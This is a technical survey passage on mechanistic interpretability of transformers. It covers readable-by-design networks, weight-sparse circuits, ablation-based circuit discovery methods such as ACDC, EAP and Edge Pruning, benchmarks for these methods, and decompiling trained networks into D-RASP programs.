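| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Ranking symbols by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

In the bracket tasks, the network labels every prefix of a fifteen-bracket string as balanced, incomplete or invalid. Extra depth didn't solve these tasks. The best of five six-layer networks reached 97.55% accuracy with one bracket type and 96.50% with two. Better training data helped more on addition, where a new mix of number lengths and more examples raised whole-answer accuracy from 2.73% to 58.48%.

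A Transformer Program largely solves the problem of finding an alignment map, since each variable in the code is already a value in the discrete network, but the code can still be hard to read. The frequency-ranking programs have 96 attention and MLP components and more than 2,000 lines of Python. Lee and colleagues traced one of these programs' mistakes by hand. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should output 4, 3, 1 but outputs 4, 4, 1. For the second place, the rest of the program scores 3 slightly above 4, at 15.894 to 15.797. One head counts the 4s correctly, but its count lowers the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445. Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors in this way, but they did not recover the ranking algorithm. I would hesitate to call a runnable program like this an interpretation.

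### Formulas instead of lookup tables

The Discrete Transformer of Zhang and colleagues builds on Transformer Programs but is designed to produce short formulas. Every variable in its residual stream is a single number. Each attention head learns to select one position and copies a number from it unchanged, so all arithmetic happens in the MLPs and the output layer. The MLPs are split into small units, most of which take two numbers and return one. As before, lowering the temperature during training turns mixtures into definite choices. Zhang and colleagues found that the choices settled somewhat after the loss fell, so a low loss alone doesn't reliably show that the network is ready for extraction.

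For each head, they then test whether it almost always attends to the position a fixed distance back, or to the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each MLP unit, they record the inputs and outputs and run symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits them. Finally, they work backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its formula until only the input is left.

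One task is the parity of the last two bits. Call the current bit x and the previous one p. The extracted code computes

v = 3.57 (p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61
output = −0.56 v + 0.17 x + 0.17 p

where the last coefficient combines two heads that both fetch p. Multiplied out, this is very nearly x + p − 2xp, which gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. The simplified formula is much easier to read, but it leaves out the duplicate head and the way the network splits the work between the MLP and the output layer. It describes the function better than it describes the components.

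Averaged over three seeds, the extracted programs score 1.00 on most of the whole-number tasks, including parity, and 0.98 on balanced parentheses. They do badly on a few tasks, scoring 0.67 on division by three and 0.02 on a simulation of magnetic motion. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes, so the benchmark favours the method. The parity result doesn't contradict the theorems about long strings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that combining information from many positions may need more layers as the string grows. At least one task, a simulated spring, lets the network read earlier outputs. If a network could do this for parity, it would need only the previous answer and the newest bit.

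### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI mostly kept the ordinary GPT-2 design but limited the number of connections, and trained their networks on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest networks. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each node location. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many channels or take part in many unrelated computations.

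They then looked for circuits behind 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. The nodes are much finer than whole heads: individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to single channels of the residual stream. An edge is one non-zero weight. To prune the network for a task, they give every node a switch and train the switches to minimise

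task loss + constant × number of nodes switched on

A node that is off outputs its average over the training text. The target loss is normally 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. For networks that predicted the training text about equally well, the circuits from sparse networks were roughly 16 times smaller than those from dense ones.

The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening quote. It then copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where that output determines whether the closing quote is single or double.

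Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was necessary by ablating only its nodes. Performance fell sharply, so it is unlikely that another part of the network could do the whole task alone, as the duplicate procedure could in Wang and colleagues' example, but a partial backup is still possible.

### The bracket-counting circuit

In another task the network has to close a list with ] if it is flat and with ]] if it is nested. The circuit works in three steps:

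1. The token embedding marks each opening bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 gives nearly equal attention to everything so far and averages the marks. Gao and colleagues call the result the nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 compares this value with a threshold. Above it, the head writes a signal for ]].

The average in step 2 is really the share of opening brackets in the text so far, which follows depth only if the texts are of similar length and contain no stray brackets. The circuit never converts this share back into a count. With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.07, we can see where it should fail:

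| Text so far | Opening brackets | Symbols | Average | Predicted ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | ] |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray [ | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | ] (wrong) |

Both failures occurred. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the network close a flat list with ]]. On long nested lists the full, unpruned network wrongly predicted ], and these errors tracked the falling value of the channel that holds the average. This is better evidence than a low task loss, because the circuit let Gao and colleagues predict mistakes on inputs unlike those used to find it. But dense networks of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the prediction probably holds for any network that averages brackets, whatever the rest of its circuit looks like. To get the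 three-step version, Gao and colleagues also removed components by hand that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate.

### Doubts about the pruned circuits

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the method on two-layer networks trained on simple stories. Sparse networks again tended to have smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable. But the pruning could also produce circuits for things the network doesn't do. Drori invented a nonsensical task in which "when leo went to the woods," must be followed by "is", and the same phrase about a girl by "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, while the sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10.

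In the circuit for "he" and "she", pruning removed everything that determines where the attention head attends, so the head spread its attention evenly instead of concentrating on the name as it did in the full network. The circuit still worked because the channels it kept respond strongly only to names. Other nodes changed their meaning. For example, one distinguished questions from statements in the pruned network but not in the original.

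The clearest test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could predict the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. When both names had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability. The full network gave the right pronoun 81% probability on average in these cases, so it cannot have been relying on the opposite of the second name's gender.

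Layer normalisation may be part of the explanation. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the normalisation then scales up what is left, so a weak contribution can become decisive. Fixing the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. It also improved their behaviour on same-gender sentences in one network but worsened it in a smaller one. A reply to the post suggests another cause, which is that pruning has many nodes to choose from and can delete sets whose effects cancel in just the right way. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate, so that the circuit has to work in the worst case.

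Drori replaced discarded nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori thinks that averages might have given more faithful circuits, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. So these results don't show that the bracket circuit is wrong, and its successful predictions about the unpruned network are evidence for it. But the results do show that small size and low task loss are not enough to establish that a circuit is faithful. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits pass causal scrubbing, which requires values with the same label to be interchangeable, only for some tasks.

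Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning for a task altogether and try to explain one MLP weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, find the places in a text where the predictions change most, and have a language model describe those places with a short Python function. To test a description, they restore the weight only where the function returns true, and then only where it returns false:

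score = min(share of the damage repaired where true, 1 − share repaired where false)

If restoring the weight where the description holds repairs 90% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repairs 5%, the score is 0.90. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and its description covers at most half the text. On text not used to write the descriptions, 15.0% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' network and 9.6% in Drori's sparse network passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense networks. Sparsity helps, but most non-zero weights in the sparse networks still have no reliable short description, and a description of when a weight matters doesn't explain its role in an algorithm.

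Another option is to limit activations instead of weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) lets only 8 of the 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer be active at a time. Given a description of a neuron, a language model was right 86.6% of the time about whether the neuron would respond to a text, compared with 60.5% for a dense network with the same loss (guessing gives 50%). For 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the predicted word's probability, and the median was 12. But each of these circuits explains one prediction on one prompt, which is much less than explaining how a network closes lists in general.

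### From the constrained network to an ordinary one

A circuit read from a constrained network describes that network, not one trained in the ordinary way. The constraint can change the algorithm the network learns. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network to output the larger of two neighbouring numbers, it normally computed the answer in an MLP. Without MLPs, the network learned an attention head that attended to the larger number and copied it.

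Replacing ordinary networks with readable ones is impractical for now. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as dense networks of similar ability. They therefore tried to connect a sparse network to an existing dense one with "bridges", which translate activations between the two in both directions. There is a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP. They trained the sparse network and the bridges together so that a run could switch from one network to the other at a bridge and still give nearly the same predictions as the dense network.

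In a test on quotes, Gao and colleagues changed the channel for quote type in the sparse network and carried the change over to the dense one. The dense network's probability of a single quote rose steeply, even though the string had opened with a double quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense network contains related information in a usable form, but they don't establish that it processes the information with the same circuit, and Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from the dense network's own weights instead, citing sparse training's extra computation and possible loss of fidelity.

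## Finding the parts that matter by ablation

Most of the connections in an ordinary trained network do little for any particular task, and researchers use ablation to find the ones that matter. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the steps that earlier researchers had followed by hand:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of inputs that produce it, and a measure of how well the network performs it.
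2. Choose the grain of the graph, such as whole heads or single neurons.
3. Ablate nodes or edges one after another, and discard those that make little difference.

They automated only the third step. The first two are still human decisions, and they affect which subgraph the search returns.

### Grain, input pairs and output measure

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Conmy and colleagues give each head separate inputs for its query, key and value, which makes about 32,000 edges. In a network with one layer and one head, the same split raises the number of edges from six to eight. The extra edges can distinguish heads that would otherwise have the same subgraph. For example, the head that finds the most frequent symbol attends uniformly, so a search could remove its query and key edges but would have to keep its value edge. A head that attended to c's would also need its key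 edge. Using neurons as nodes, or a separate node for each position, gives still more detail but makes the search longer.

Each test input, called the clean input, usually gets a corrupted partner that resembles it but has a different answer. For parity, the partner of 0110 could be 0100. The search can't detect a component that responds only to what the two strings share, such as their length, because the component's output is the same on both. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) points out that when the task is to complete a sentence with the right name, swapping the names can make different heads look necessary than changing the sentence template does.

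The output measure is often the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's predictions p and the circuit's predictions q:

KL(p, q) = sum over symbols y of p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y))

The divergence is zero if the network and the circuit give exactly the same probabilities, and positive otherwise. If the network is almost certain of one name and the circuit gives that name a probability of one half, the divergence is about log 2, or 0.69.

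Removing components can raise the logit difference as well as lower it. In one run of an early version of their algorithm, Conmy and colleagues saw it range from 1.5 to 5.0, when the value to match was about 3.55. A search designed to keep the logit difference high also discards heads that lower the right answer's score, even though these heads are part of how the network works. Conmy and colleagues consider KL divergence the least flawed measure they tried, but even with KL their search kept such heads only at very low thresholds.

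### What to put in place of a removed part

Suppose head A always outputs 5, while head B outputs 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the other half. A later component adds the two and answers "yes" if the total is above 10. The totals are 9 and 11, so it says "yes" half the time. Four kinds of ablation change the following shares of answers:

| Replacement value | Ablating A | Ablating B |
|---|---|---|
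| Zero | 50% | 50% |
| Average over all inputs | 0% | 50% |
| Value on a random other input | 0% | 50% |
| Value on a partner with the opposite answer | 0% | 100% |

Zero ablation makes A look necessary because the later component relies on A's constant output of 5. The other methods make A look unnecessary because that output carries no information about the input. Both results are correct, so a researcher has to decide whether constants belong in the circuit.

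Setting a component's output to zero puts the network in states it never normally reaches. With A or B at zero, the total is 4, 5 or 6, and the later component's response to such totals is little evidence of how it normally works. Using an average can cause the same problem. Replacing B with its average gives a total of exactly 10, which never normally occurs, and with a cut-off of 9.9 every answer would have been "yes" instead of "no". Averaging also removes all the variation in a component's output, including variation that is unrelated to the task but that later components may need.

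Resampling inserts a value that the component produces on some other input. Chan and colleagues defended it in 2022 by arguing that zeros and averages take the network too far from activations it could have. Conmy and colleagues prefer it because more interpretability projects have used it. The results depend on the comparison set. In the table, random partners produce half the effect of opposite ones, because half the time they supply the value B already had. If B had the same value on every pair in the set, it would look as unnecessary as A.

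### Two heads that do the same job

Redundancy causes problems for ablation whatever replacement value is used. Suppose two heads, A and B, each output 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the network's score is min(1, A + B), so either head alone is enough for a score of 1.

| Heads replaced by their corrupted values | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |

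Tested alone, each head looks dispensable. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, measure this kind of dependence between two edges as an interaction, which works equally well for two heads:

interaction(A, B) = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

Here the interaction is −1 − 0 − 0 = −1. When the interaction isn't zero, the separate effects don't add up to the joint effect. A researcher could test every pair, but 32,000 edges make about half a billion pairs, and three heads could perform the same function as easily as two. Practical algorithms therefore take shortcuts, and they differ in how they treat these two heads.

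### Greedy removal

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works backwards from the output:

```
H = the whole graph
for each node v, from the output back to the input:
    for each edge w -> v:
        H_new = H without that edge
        if KL(network, H_new) - KL(network, H) < threshold:
            H = H_new
return H
```

A removed edge carries its value from the corrupted input for the rest of the search, so each test takes the earlier removals into account. This keeps ACDC from dropping both redundant heads. If it tests A first, it removes A without hurting performance and then finds that B is necessary, while starting with B leads it to keep A. Either result is sufficient but incomplete, and the test order determines which one ACDC finds. Conmy and colleagues found one task on which the order affected their results.

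ACDC kept 68 edges on a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. All 68 belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

The main drawback is that the method is slow, since the network has to run again for every edge tested. The threshold also applies to each removal separately, so small losses can add up. With a threshold of 0.001, a thousand removals could raise the divergence by almost 1, which is more than the 0.69 for a random guess between two names.

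### Estimating every effect from a gradient

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid testing edges one at a time. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output measure changes as an activation changes:

score(j → i) = (j's corrupted output − j's clean output) · gradient of the measure at i's input

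The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The procedure is:

1. Run the network on the clean and the corrupted input, and record every component's output.
2. Compute the gradients for the clean input in one backward pass.
3. Score every edge, average the scores over the input pairs, and keep the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair, however many edges the graph has (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025).

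The estimate assumes that the measure changes linearly between the two inputs, which isn't true for the redundant heads. On the clean input, A + B is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change in either head has no effect and both gradients are zero. EAP therefore gives both heads a score of zero and could drop both. EAP also can't use KL divergence as its measure, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been removed, so every gradient there is zero. Syed and colleagues use measures such as the logit difference instead.

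EAP-IG, a variant that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed in 2024, takes the gradient at several points between the two inputs and averages it. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes this as applying every replacement partially. For the redundant heads, four evenly spaced points give:

| Share of the way from corrupted to clean | A + B | Gradient for each head |
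|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3/8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5/8 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 7/8 | 1.75 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5, so each head scores −0.5 and the two scores add up to the true joint effect of −1. EAP-IG would keep both heads. But two independent heads that each supplied half the answer would get the same scores, so the scores don't show that these heads are redundant.

A researcher still has to choose k. The Mamba paper sorts the edges by score and uses a binary search to find the smallest set that reaches a target performance.

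### Trainable gates

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, let gradient descent choose the edges. Gao and colleagues' pruning puts a switch on every node; Edge Pruning puts a gate z, between 0 and 1, on every edge as well. The network's own weights stay fixed. Component i receives

input to i = sum over earlier j of [ z(j,i) × j's output + (1 − z(j,i)) × j's corrupted output ]

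An open gate (z = 1) passes on the output normally, and a closed one (z = 0) substitutes the value from the corrupted input. Training minimises

loss = KL(network, gated network) + λ₁ (t − s) + λ₂ (t − s)²

where s is the share of edges removed and t is a target that rises during training. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ also change during training, so that the penalty grows when s falls behind t.

A half-open gate doesn't settle whether an edge belongs to the circuit, so the method pushes gates towards the two ends. Each gate has a trainable number a. At every step the method draws a random u between 0 and 1 and computes

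r = sigmoid( (2/3) × log(u / (1 − u)) + a )
z = 1.2 r − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For u = 0.5, a = 3 gives r = 0.95 and a fully open gate, a = 0 gives a half-open gate, and a = −3 gives a closed gate. The stretching in the second line lets a gate reach exactly 0 or 1, which the sigmoid can only approach. After training, the method rounds every gate to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues also needed gates on whole nodes, because it was hard to remove enough edges with edge gates alone.

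All the gates train together, so the value of an edge depends on which others are open. With the two redundant heads, the penalty favours closing one of them, and which one closes may depend on the random draws. Bhaskar and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2 small. For each of three tasks, they pruned the model 12 times and got circuits of nearly the same size and divergence. But any two circuits for a task typically shared only 50% to 70% of their combined edges, which suggests that some components are interchangeable.

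They also compared the three methods on the name task with 30 sentence templates, removing 96.6% of the edges each time:

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5 h 13 min | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 3 h 24 min |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 min | 0.20 | 51 min |

The ACDC and EAP circuits did worse than random guessing between the two names. With a single template the methods were much closer, so a narrow set of prompts can hide the weakness of the methods that need less compute. The comparison somewhat favours Edge Pruning, because it trains on the divergence that the table reports, and EAP cannot use that divergence. Huang and colleagues use trained gates as a step towards extracting programs, which the next section describes.

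Bhaskar and colleagues suggest using a fast method such as EAP to narrow the field before a slower search. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, does this for a search by reinforcement learning, keeping the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small with the highest EAP-IG scores, and reports what it costs. Khadka's measure of faithfulness is

f = 1 − KL(network, circuit) / KL(network, graph with every edge cut)

so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than an empty circuit. Before any further pruning, the 3,000 edges scored between 0.85 and 1.00, depending on the task. The search that follows can't recover an edge that this first step has discarded.

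### Networks with a circuit known in advance

The circuits that people have found by hand in language models may contain mistakes, so they are not a certain answer to check against. Tracr compiles a RASP program into weights, so the researcher knows which edges carry out the program. Conmy and colleagues used it to test ACDC on two programs, one that computes the proportion of x's so far and one that reverses a list. With zero ablation, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. Edge Pruning also recovered both with zero ablation.

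ACDC did badly when it used replacement values from corrupted inputs, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.679 on proportions and 0.200 on reversal. The AUC is 1 if a method ranks every true edge above every other edge and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random. Conmy and colleagues draw the curve pessimistically between the thresholds they tried, which lowers the scores, but the difference from zero ablation is still large. Part of the reason may be that some components, like the constant head in the earlier example, have the same output on the original and corrupted inputs, so zero ablation detects them but resampling doesn't.

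Compiled weights are probably too easy a test of the search. They contain little besides the program, so removing an edge outside the circuit tends to have no effect, and even a tiny threshold separates it from the edges inside. In a trained network, the search has to handle many weak effects and partial duplicates.

InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, is meant to be more realistic. As Tan and colleagues explain, its method trains a new transformer to carry out the same computation as a compiled network through the same circuit, but with weights that look more like those of an ordinary network. When they applied the method to 30 more programs, 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour and another program took too long to compile. The remaining networks are the ones that could learn a planned circuit, and an ordinary network may not be organised so neatly.

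Tan and colleagues then reran the standard methods on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. They left out Edge Pruning but included its closest relative, a version of Subnetwork Probing that also trains gates on edges:

| Method | AUC | Chosen edges that are correct | True edges found | Behaviour gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 71% | 56% | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 58% | 58% | 0.054 |
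| EAP | 0.960 | 60% | 59% | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork Probing (edges) | 0.855 | 50% | 47% | 0.047 |

The two middle columns are for circuits with no more edges than the true one. The behaviour gap measures how far circuits of various sizes fall short of the network's performance, and 0 is the best score. It is a mean over the 16 networks, while the other columns are medians.

These methods missed over 40% of the true edges despite an AUC of 0.97. AUC can be this high because true edges are rare. Suppose 15 of 262 edges are true, and a method ranks an average of seven wrong edges above each true one. Its AUC is 1 − 7/247, or 0.97, even though about half of its top 15 edges may be wrong.

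The trained gates preserved behaviour nearly as well as ACDC but were clearly worse at finding the right edges. A low divergence, like Edge Pruning's on the name task, is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the edges the network uses. The ranking also depends on the scoring. When Tan and colleagues calculated the AUC from only ten circuit sizes, EAP-IG rather than ACDC had the highest median.

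As a check, Conmy and colleagues also searched for circuits in networks whose weights they had reset. Every method reached a much lower divergence on trained networks than on reset ones, as it should. But Subnetwork Probing, especially with zero ablation, also lowered the divergence on reset networks, so it may be more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

### Comparing two subgraphs

Sheng and Fu cite Miller and colleagues (2024), among other evidence, to show that the choice of ablation and measure can change a circuit's faithfulness score. Their own experiments show that the method of comparison also matters. They trained transformers to predict the next step in short formal proofs and compared the circuits of a dense network with those of a network that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero.

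Sheng and Fu listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.666, equivalent to the lists sharing about eight of their ten heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same low-numbered heads for both networks. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, equivalent to the lists sharing about half a head.

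Sheng and Fu also compared groups of connections instead of heads. The overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for groups drawn at random in proportion to their scores. High overlap can be just as uninformative. Two extractions from the same sparse network overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the extraction rule, the threshold, the tie-breaking method and a random baseline.

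### Why a subgraph is tied to templates and lengths

Resampling usually copies a value from the same position in the corrupted string, so the strings in a pair need the same length and layout. A graph with one node per head can run on strings of any length, unlike one with a node for every position, but the search still keeps only what the tested strings require. For example, if a network can handle brackets nested four deep but the test strings go only two deep, a head that just blocks a fifth opening bracket would never affect an answer, so the search would drop it.

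A circuit can be perfect on strings of one length and badly wrong on strings of another. For example, a network might count a symbol by dividing the symbol's share of the string by a start marker's share, which a separate head computes. If all the test strings have ten symbols, that head always outputs 0.1. Neither averaging nor resampling changes its output, so the search drops it. On strings of 100 symbols, the marker's share should be 0.01, but the circuit still uses 0.1, so its counts are ten times too small.

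In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured how well circuits transfer in three language models. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with a question about one box. A circuit they found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Their faithfulness measure is a ratio like Khadka's, but uses logit differences.

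They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter. Then they took 136 pairs of variants and tested each circuit on the other variant's prompts:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits transferred | 43 |
| Only one transferred | 86 |
| Neither transferred | 7 |

Rai and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for the same task. That is plausible for the seven pairs in the last row, but EAP-IG's scores are estimates and each circuit kept only the top 5% of edges, so some failures may come from how the circuits were extracted. Changing the variant also didn't always matter, since all nine pairs transferred in both directions when the task was completing a repeated sequence.

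Searching on a more varied set of prompts helps with coverage but can merge separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task and extracted a single circuit:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mix | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores well on both tasks, but 15% of its edges appear only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. Interpreting it as one algorithm would be a mistake, and its faithfulness scores would not show this. Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts by their individual edge scores and extracting a circuit from each group, and they treat the groups as hypotheses to test. With a formal language, a researcher can also generate as many strings as needed at each length and nesting depth, extract a circuit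 from each set, and check whether that circuit works on the other sets.

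## Rewriting the whole network as a short program

A pruned graph shows which heads and MLPs a network needs for a task, but someone still has to work out what each of them computes. Huang and colleagues instead start by rewriting the entire network as a program, in which every line names an operation, and then prune the program. They call this decompiling. Unlike the Transformer Programs described earlier, it works on networks trained in the ordinary way.

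They also wanted to test a conjecture from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that a transformer trained on short strings will stay correct on longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task. The evidence came from comparing tasks that have short programs with tasks that seem to have none. It was still unclear whether the networks that generalised were running such programs.

### D-RASP

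The target language, Decompiled RASP (D-RASP), is closer to a real transformer than RASP is. Its selectors hold a numerical score for each pair of positions instead of a true or false value, and *aggregate* turns the scores into weights with softmax, as an attention head does.

Every program starts with two variables. *token* gives each position a vector with a 1 in the entry for its symbol and 0 in all the others. *pos* does the same for the position's number. Four operations build on these:

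| Operation | Result at position i | Part of the network |
|---|---|---|
| select(q, k, A) | A score q(i)ᵀ A k(j) for every position j up to i | Queries and keys |
| aggregate(s, v) | The average of v, weighted by the softmax of the scores s | Values |
| element_wise_op(v, w, ...) | Any function of v(i), w(i), ... | MLP |
| project(v, A) | A v(i), a contribution to the logits | Unembedding |

The last line of a program adds up the contributions and applies softmax, or a sigmoid if the task is to predict every symbol that may come next.

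When *q* and *k* are both *token*, the matrix *A* has a row and a column for each symbol. The entry in row *a* and column *b* is the score that a position holding symbol *a* gives to a position holding symbol *b*, so a person can read the matrix directly. Earlier translations from transformers into logic usually produced a formula for each dimension of the residual stream, and single dimensions are rarely interpretable. The length of a D-RASP program doesn't depend on how many dimensions the network has.

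### The translation for one layer and one head

Ignoring layer normalisation for now, the residual stream at position i starts as

y(i) = E token(i) + P pos(i)

where E and P hold the learned embeddings. The head's score between positions i and j is the dot product of Q y(i) and K y(j):

score(i, j) = (E token(i) + P pos(i))ᵀ Qᵀ K (E token(j) + P pos(j))

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

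```
  token(i)' [E'Q'K E] token(j)
+ token(i)' [E'Q'K P] pos(j)
+ pos(i)'   [P'Q'K E] token(j)
+ pos(i)'   [P'Q'K P] pos(j)          (' marks a transpose)
```

Each square bracket contains only weights, so it is a fixed matrix, and each term is one *select*. The four selectors add up to exactly the head's score, so applying softmax to their sum gives the head's attention weights.

The head averages y with these weights and multiplies the result by a matrix V. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so two aggregates are enough: a1, the average of *token*, and a2, the average of *pos*. After the head, the residual stream is

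E token + P pos + V E a1 + V P a2

The MLP reads this sum, so its output m is a function of the four variables, which makes it one elementwise operation. The unembedding is linear, so each of the five terms can have its own projection. Leaving out the matrices, the whole network becomes:

```
scores = select(token, token) + select(token, pos)
       + select(pos, token)   + select(pos, pos)
a1     = aggregate(scores, token)
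a2     = aggregate(scores, pos)
m      = element_wise_op(token, pos, a1, a2)
logits = project(token) + project(pos)
       + project(a1) + project(a2) + project(m)
output = softmax(logits)
```

This program has 13 lines, one per operation. For the most-frequent-symbol task, pruning leaves only three of them: the aggregate that produces a1, the projection of a1 and the softmax. Pruning also removes all the aggregate's selectors, which makes the weights equal.

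Huang and colleagues prove that the construction works for any number of layers. If the residual stream entering a layer is a sum of matrices times variables, the scores again multiply out into one term for each pair of variables, and the stream leaving the layer is another such sum. Before pruning, the resulting program gives exactly the network's outputs. The residual stream at every layer is also a linear function of the program's variables, so the program comes with an alignment map and matches the network internally.

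### The linear layer-norm assumption

The derivation depends on multiplying out sums, and the division in layer normalisation prevents this. If one term in the sum doubles, the divisor changes and every other term shrinks or grows with it, so the terms can't have separate lines. The theorem therefore assumes that a constant can replace the divisor:

γ (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β   becomes   γ′ (x − mean) + β

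The theorem assumes that the two sides are exactly equal. In practice, Huang and colleagues accept small differences and train the constants γ′ to preserve the network's predictions. They justify the assumption partly by citing Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned language models to satisfy it with little loss of performance. This shows that a network can work without the division, but a network without this fine-tuning may still rely on it.

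### From 16 million lines to three

The translation grows quickly with depth. Each head averages every variable that exists so far, so four heads turn v variables into 5v. Splitting the MLPs, a step described below, doubles this to 10v. Each head also needs a selector for every pair of variables, which makes 4v² selectors per layer. For a network with four layers of four heads:

| Layer | Variables before it | Selectors | Variables after it |
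|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 20,000 |

The program has 16,201,616 lines, including 40,000 for the other operations. A network with one layer of four heads needs 56 lines. Huang and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the most-frequent-symbol task, and both programs shrank to the same three lines.

The pruning never writes out the full program. It uses trained gates, much like Edge Pruning, and the loss is again the KL divergence from the network plus a penalty on the number of edges. A removed edge carries a constant vector, which training chooses to do as little damage as possible. There are three stages:

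1. **Components.** The gates are on edges between whole heads, MLPs and embeddings. Closing one removes every line whose route passes through that edge. The layer-norm constants are trained at the same time.
2. **Paths.** The surviving graph expands into separate routes, each of which is a variable of the program, and the gates remove routes.
3. **Products.** Each head's score expands into pairs of variables, and the gates remove selectors.

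In the third stage, a selector can still affect attention after a constant replaces its query, because the score still depends on the key. The head might, for example, always favour the start symbol. If a constant replaces the key, the selector has no effect, because it adds the same number to every position's score, which doesn't change the softmax output.

Repeating the search with different penalties gives a range of programs, from long and accurate to short and inaccurate. The chosen program is the shortest one with a match accuracy of at least 90%. *Decompiling Transformers*, a companion website by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, lets readers compare the shorter and longer programs for each network.

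### Splitting MLPs and naming matrices

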